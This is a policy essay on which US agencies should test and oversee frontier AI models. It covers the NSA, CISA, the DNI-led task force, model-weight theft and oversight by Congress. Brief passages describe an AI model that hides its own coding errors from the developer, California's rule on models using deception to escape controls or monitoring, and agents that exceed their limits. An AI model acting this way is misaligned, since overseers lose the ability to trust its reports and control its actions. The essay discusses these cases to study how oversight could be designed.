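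CISA would get involved only if someone had tampered with the bank's model or its data. It could help the bank find the intruder, but the financial regulators would still decide whether the loans were lawful. The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also includes the regulator of national banks, so it has far more authority over a biased lending model than any security agency does.

A deceptive model is the hardest case. Suppose a developer tells its model to check code for errors, and the model hides errors it made itself. CISA and the NSA have published advice on AI agents that exceed their limits, but the developer is free to ignore it. If the developer had lent the model to the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre, testers there might notice the deception, but they could not delay the release.

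California comes closest to requiring developers to report deception by their models. Its law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls or monitoring. But the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and developers don't have to report it if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. The exception is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to stop running such tests, but it lets them keep some of the best evidence about deception to themselves.

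State law may not be a lasting answer. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. That is a fair point, since states cannot negotiate with China or see classified evidence. But Congress has had years to act and has not, while California's rule is at least in force.

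Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would change the law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models, with no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block a dangerous model and would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, so their sponsors evidently do not see regulating these models as a job for the NSA or CISA.

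The agencies have much more to do when someone steals a model's weights. A 2016 presidential directive makes the FBI responsible for pursuing the culprits in a major cyber incident, CISA for helping the victim, and the DNI's office for coordinating intelligence. The NSA can search foreign communications for signs of the stolen model. If the thief is an American employee with no foreign ties, the NSA mostly has to leave the case to the FBI. Prosecutors can bring economic espionage charges, which carry up to 15 years in prison, against someone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to the company that received the weights, and the Treasury can freeze the company's assets.

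Nearly all of these powers apply only once a developer's model weights have been stolen. Before then, federal agencies generally cannot require the developer to protect its weights better, except through a contract.

In the last case, a criminal group in eastern Europe downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on rented servers in Ohio and uses it to lock a hospital's records. The NSA can follow the group's communications abroad, and Cyber Command may be able to disrupt its computers there. The FBI is responsible for the servers in Ohio and can ask a judge for a warrant. CISA can help the hospital if asked and warn others about the group's methods. It can also order civilian agencies to remove the same model if it endangers their networks, but it cannot order the hospital to do so.

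Commerce can also ban business dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 when it stopped Kaspersky from selling software in the United States. It could try the same with a Chinese model. A ban might keep American companies from building products on the model, but it would do little about criminals abroad, who can run a downloaded copy without a contract or updates. No American agency can make them delete their copies or order the Chinese developer to put better safeguards in the next version.

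## Should intelligence agencies lead?

Congress has given none of these agencies general power over AI developers, so the president can choose who leads the government's dealings with those companies. On 4 October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. This revived a dispute from the spring over whether intelligence or civilian agencies should be in charge.

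Testing AI models and setting AI policy are separate jobs, though people on both sides often treat them as one. Testing what a model can do to a computer network takes technical experts and some secret knowledge. Setting policy involves children, jobs, loans and trade as well as hacking. The NSA has a strong case for leading the testing, at least for hacking, but the DNI has a much weaker case for leading policy.

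### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton shares the leadership with three officials from outside the intelligence agencies: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office (Chang, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The vice president, the secretaries of war and the Treasury, and David Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

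Clayton is a lawyer who has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the investment firm Apollo and served as US attorney in New York, according to his official ODNI biography. In an interview that Chang cites, Clayton said he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue" with AI companies, and gave as an example the risk models that the financial industry developed with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. But banks listen to the Federal Reserve partly because it can punish them by law, and the task force has no legal power over AI companies.

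It can coordinate federal agencies, and its leaders can use the powers of their own offices, such as the FTC's investigations and the Pentagon's contracts. Kupor can help agencies recruit. In its June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the White House had already told Kupor's office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists.

Trump asked the task force to keep America ahead in AI and to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its charter gives it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials formally adopted the charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The task force is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House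 AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which partly settles the question of how much oversight AI needs before the officials have worked it out.

At the October meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross are to run a working group on the September accord with AI companies, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael's reporting system is meant to cover jailbreaks as well as breaches and hacks. The task force's most concrete demand since then is that developers hire outside auditors by 31 December.

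On 6 November the Justice Department launched a body with a very similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Bonk, 2026). It is unclear whether that body answers to Clayton's.

CISA has no publicly known place in Clayton's group. The day after Trump's announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen". Four weeks later little had changed, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA employees may be helping unannounced, but the agency deals with those operators every day, and leaving it out of the public membership makes it harder for a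 water utility to know whom to call.

### The case for an intelligence lead

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the simplest argument for the NSA in May, when he called it the place "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One. The NSA's staff already have security clearances, which a new employee elsewhere may wait months to get, and they know from experience how intruders get caught.

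The best reply is that the NSA could lend this knowledge to a civilian centre by sending staff and classified test tasks. The centre would combine these tasks with tests for risks that the NSA knows little about. Himes seems to want something similar, since he also argued for a Commerce Department role and said, "Across the government, we should be looking at these capabilities." But the NSA will not want to hand over a software flaw that it is using against a foreign government, so a test built on that flaw probably has to stay inside the agency.

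A stolen model would be a disaster, and supporters of an intelligence lead can also point out that the NSA's buildings and networks are designed to keep out foreign spies. November's breach of the systems that the CIA and the DNI's office use to gather public information is weak evidence against this argument, because *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reports that no classified information leaked. A better objection is that other departments have secure facilities too. The Energy Department's laboratories protect the designs of nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements that allow work in classified settings.

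The record on speed is mixed. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before CISA got full access. But the Commerce Department's centre and its British counterpart took only a week to publish a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. A quick test seems to depend mainly on having staff, computers and access to the model ready, which any well-funded agency can arrange. Intelligence agencies can also be slow at work that is clearly theirs. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

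These arguments give little support for putting the DNI in charge, since the DNI runs no testing laboratory. The NSA's testers work for the Department of War, so making Clayton chairman does not by itself bring their skills into the discussion. The better argument for Clayton is his rank. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", which a testing centre with $10 million a year and no permanent leader could hardly do. Clayton also argues that the country must be first in AI to deal with risks from its adversaries, and the DNI sees more secret evidence about those adversaries than almost anyone.

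But this access to evidence makes the double role awkward. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Clayton described the DNI as the president's principal adviser on intelligence related to national security. Such advisers are supposed to report what they know and let others choose the policy. Clayton now leads "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If his analysts concluded that China is further behind in AI than officials have claimed, their finding would weaken the case their own boss has made for moving fast. The agencies' standards require analysts to ignore such pressure, but a careful analyst would still notice it.

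Senators were already worried about political influence over the DNI. When Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, for the post, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the White House wanted someone to "provide the narrative it wants, not the intelligence we need". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said the country did not need a "weaponized" DNI. Lawfare called the reaction unusually frank. The senators were talking about Pulte, not Clayton, but any DNI who also makes AI policy will invite the same suspicion.

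### The case for a civilian lead

Supporters of civilian leadership disagree about which body should lead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggests that Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. It does not think the existing agencies are ready, and it doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risks. In its March 2025 proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI favoured the Commerce Department and described a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. Those proposals came a year before Mythos Preview, so they may not reflect OpenAI's view of the NSA's present role.

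Jen Easterly, who directed CISA under Biden, wants the agency to have the power and resources to work with AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators to "urgently find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). This is an argument for CISA to lead the repairs, not to decide which models are dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes a little further, proposing to put CISA in charge of cybersecurity for a new AI sector.

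The strongest argument for a civilian lead is that a civilian agency can publish its results. Defenders of the NSA can answer that a civilian agency may also stop publishing, as the Commerce Department's centre partly did in June on White House instructions. A civilian lead would therefore also need a legal duty to publish. Publication is still easier for a civilian agency, because the centre can start with unclassified tests, whereas the NSA has to decide what it can safely declassify.

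Civilian bodies can also cover risks other than hacking, such as models giving help with pathogens or agents ignoring their limits. The strongest counterargument is that whoever leads can ask others for help. Clayton's task force has already requested advice on biosecurity and the control of models, and Ferguson's FTC deals with harm to consumers. This works reasonably well for policy but less well for testing under the June order, because the NSA's decision about a model depends only on how well the model can hack.

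NSA access to their models could make American AI companies less trusted abroad, where they sell to banks, hospitals and governments. In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed how the agency collected data from American technology companies, which then had to reassure their foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt might reasonably ask what the NSA did with a model during its 30 days of access. Some companies evidently accept this risk. Anthropic, for example, supplies the NSA while suing the NSA's parent department.

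Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications with the NSA for decades and may trust it more than any office at Commerce. Allies outside that group, such as Japan and Germany, have less reason to trust it. Civilian institutes can share test methods and results with all of them, and the American and British centres have already published joint results. If the United States wants other countries to accept its tests, a civilian agency is the better choice to present them.

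### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA decides which models count as covered and also uses AI models itself, reportedly including Mythos for its work on American military networks and foreign ones. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told the August conference that the agency would "take advantage" of access to models, according to Defense One.

The NSA's interest in using frontier models could make it too strict or too lenient in overseeing them. A model is most useful to the agency before others have it, because foreign targets have not yet used it to repair their systems. The NSA would therefore gain from calling a model dangerous and asking for a slower release. It might also be lenient with a model from a supplier whose help it needs. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

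An agency can give expert advice on a product without making the final decision about it. The Air Force knows a great deal about aircraft, but the government does not ask it to certify airliners. The same reasoning applies to the NSA, even though users make the best judges and the NSA defends networks as well as attacking them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the problem more serious. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", and the company sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action and, according to the Brennan Center, concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The dispute was unresolved in late August. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models.

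Both sides have reasonable arguments. Military commanders cannot plan around a tool whose supplier may forbid a lawful mission, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But a company may normally choose what it sells, and "all lawful purposes" covers whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, discusses the dispute in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz. In his view, NSPM-11 settles who controls a system once the military is using it, by barring suppliers from disabling it. It leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what the system may do. Nguyen thinks Congress should.

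Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in the same piece, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. Himes warned in May that a long fight could become "a massive liability" for national security, though he did not think it had set back the intelligence agencies in the near term.

The dispute matters for oversight because the official who decides whether Anthropic's models count as covered works for a department that Anthropic is suing. That official is the NSA Director, Joshua Rudd, whose confirmation the Washington Examiner reported in March and who answers to the Secretary of War. If Rudd decided that a new Anthropic model was covered and officials then asked the company to delay it, the decision could look like retaliation even if it was correct.

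An outsider could not easily tell the difference by counting cases. Suppose the NSA examined twelve unreleased models in a year, three of them from Anthropic, and officials slowed four of the twelve. If they paid no attention to who made each model, the chance that the four would include at least two of Anthropic's three is

(3 × 36 + 9) / 495 ≈ 0.24, or 24%.

There are 495 ways to choose four models out of twelve, and 117 of them include two or all three of Anthropic's. A result that looks suspicious would therefore happen by chance about one year in four. To detect favouritism, someone has to read the test scores and the reasons for each decision.

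### Safeguards and oversight by Congress

Some safeguards exist. Developers lend their unreleased models voluntarily, and the June order provides for limits on how the government may use them. Kosiba said that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That helps protect people from unlawful surveillance, but it does not help a company that thinks the NSA has judged its model unfairly, and the benchmark has no outside check.

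In NSPM-11, the White House relies mainly on the chain of command. Horowitz supports this principle and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. But he says it works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances, and he doubts that everyone will trust this administration to do so. In a dispute over an Anthropic model, the chain of command also goes directly to the Secretary of War.

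The NSA's inspector general is more independent. The Senate confirms the inspector general, who can examine classified records and report to Congress. The office could compare scores with decisions and interview the testers. It can recommend changes but cannot overrule the Director.

In Congress, several committees share the work:

| Committees | What they can examine |
|---|---|
| House and Senate Intelligence | The NSA's secret work, the DNI's office and their budgets |
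| House and Senate Armed Services | The NSA as part of the Department of War, Cyber Command, the dispute with Anthropic |
| House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | CISA |
| House Science; Senate Commerce | NIST and its testing centre |
| House and Senate Appropriations | How much money each agency gets |

The Intelligence Committees are best placed to look at classified tests, because their members and staff can read the results. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Testing a commercial model may not count as an intelligence activity, since the NSA could describe it as cybersecurity work. Either way, Himes and Warner can ask about the tests in closed meetings, but they would normally need the support of their committee's chair or a majority of its members to compel an answer.

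Congress could remove the doubt through the law that authorises the intelligence agencies' work each year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out of committee on 20 May, two weeks before the June order. One section covers standards for intelligence analysis. Another covers a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which suggests senators see some value in putting intelligence expertise inside a civilian department. They could add a requirement to report every model the NSA examines, its score, any delay officials requested and their reasons. The report could be classified and still let the committees look for favouritism. Nguyen also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the memorandum's limits on surveillance into law.

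### CISA's capacity

CISA was a much stronger candidate for a leading role in January 2025 than it is now. These figures come mostly from Axios, which examined the agency in May 2026:

| | CISA since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Staff | Lost about a third through buyouts and budget cuts |
| Further cuts | The president's next budget proposed removing up to 766 more full-time jobs, about a quarter of the staff |
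| New hiring | The acting director planned to fill more than 300 "mission critical" jobs |
| Budget | The same proposal would cut up to $707 million |
| Director | The Senate had confirmed nobody; the nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 and Nick Andersen is acting director |
| AI leadership | The chief AI officer left in 2025 and CISA had not replaced her |

If CISA lost a third of its staff and then a quarter of the rest, it would have half as many people as at the start of 2025. The 300 new employees would replace only some of those lost. But Congress sets the budget and does not have to accept the president's proposal. The Brennan Center adds that the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, whom the agency cannot quickly replace with new recruits.

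Former officials are most worried about CISA's ability to advise the White House and bring companies together. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, told Axios that the agency would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it now lacks "the bench strength". Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, said the agency should help make the plan rather than wait for "marching orders". People in industry complained that they no longer knew which CISA employees to contact with information about threats. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role focused on cybersecurity was probably the best anyone could expect.

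CISA still seems able to issue orders and warnings, but its ability to coordinate with industry has suffered more. Since those interviews, it has shortened the deadlines for federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws, used Mythos Preview on government code and responded to the PHP flaws within days. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well it protected critical infrastructure.

The administration is partly responsible for CISA's weakness. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with Chris Krebs, its first director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA could not take over frontier AI oversight next month. But Congress could pay to rebuild it, so its present condition is a poor reason to give intelligence agencies the job permanently.

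The NSA has had trouble too. Trump dismissed its director, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, Rudd, until eleven months later. But the NSA avoided steep budget cuts, which is largely why it looks like the obvious choice today.

### The British arrangement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Like its American counterpart, it depends on developers to provide unreleased models and cannot block a release. It gets help from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the government taskforce that grew into the institute in 2023.

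GCHQ, like the NSA, breaks into foreign networks, so it too has an interest in models that can hack. But it advises the institute and does not decide what the institute publishes. The institute's testers can use GCHQ's knowledge of real attacks and still release scores that outsiders can examine. This arrangement answers the main practical argument for having intelligence agencies lead, at least for most tests of hacking skill.

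The comparison with Britain has limits. Most leading developers are American, so British officials have faced fewer decisions about whether to restrict a model. A civilian institute is also subject to politics. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards security, and no statute prevents them from changing it again.

The United States could copy the useful part without creating a new agency. The Commerce Department's centre would test models and publish scores, and the NSA would supply advice and run the few tests that depend on secrets it cannot share. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided the work in much the same way. The centre would need more money, but its British counterpart's budget is about $80 million a year, roughly a ninth of the cut Trump proposed for CISA.
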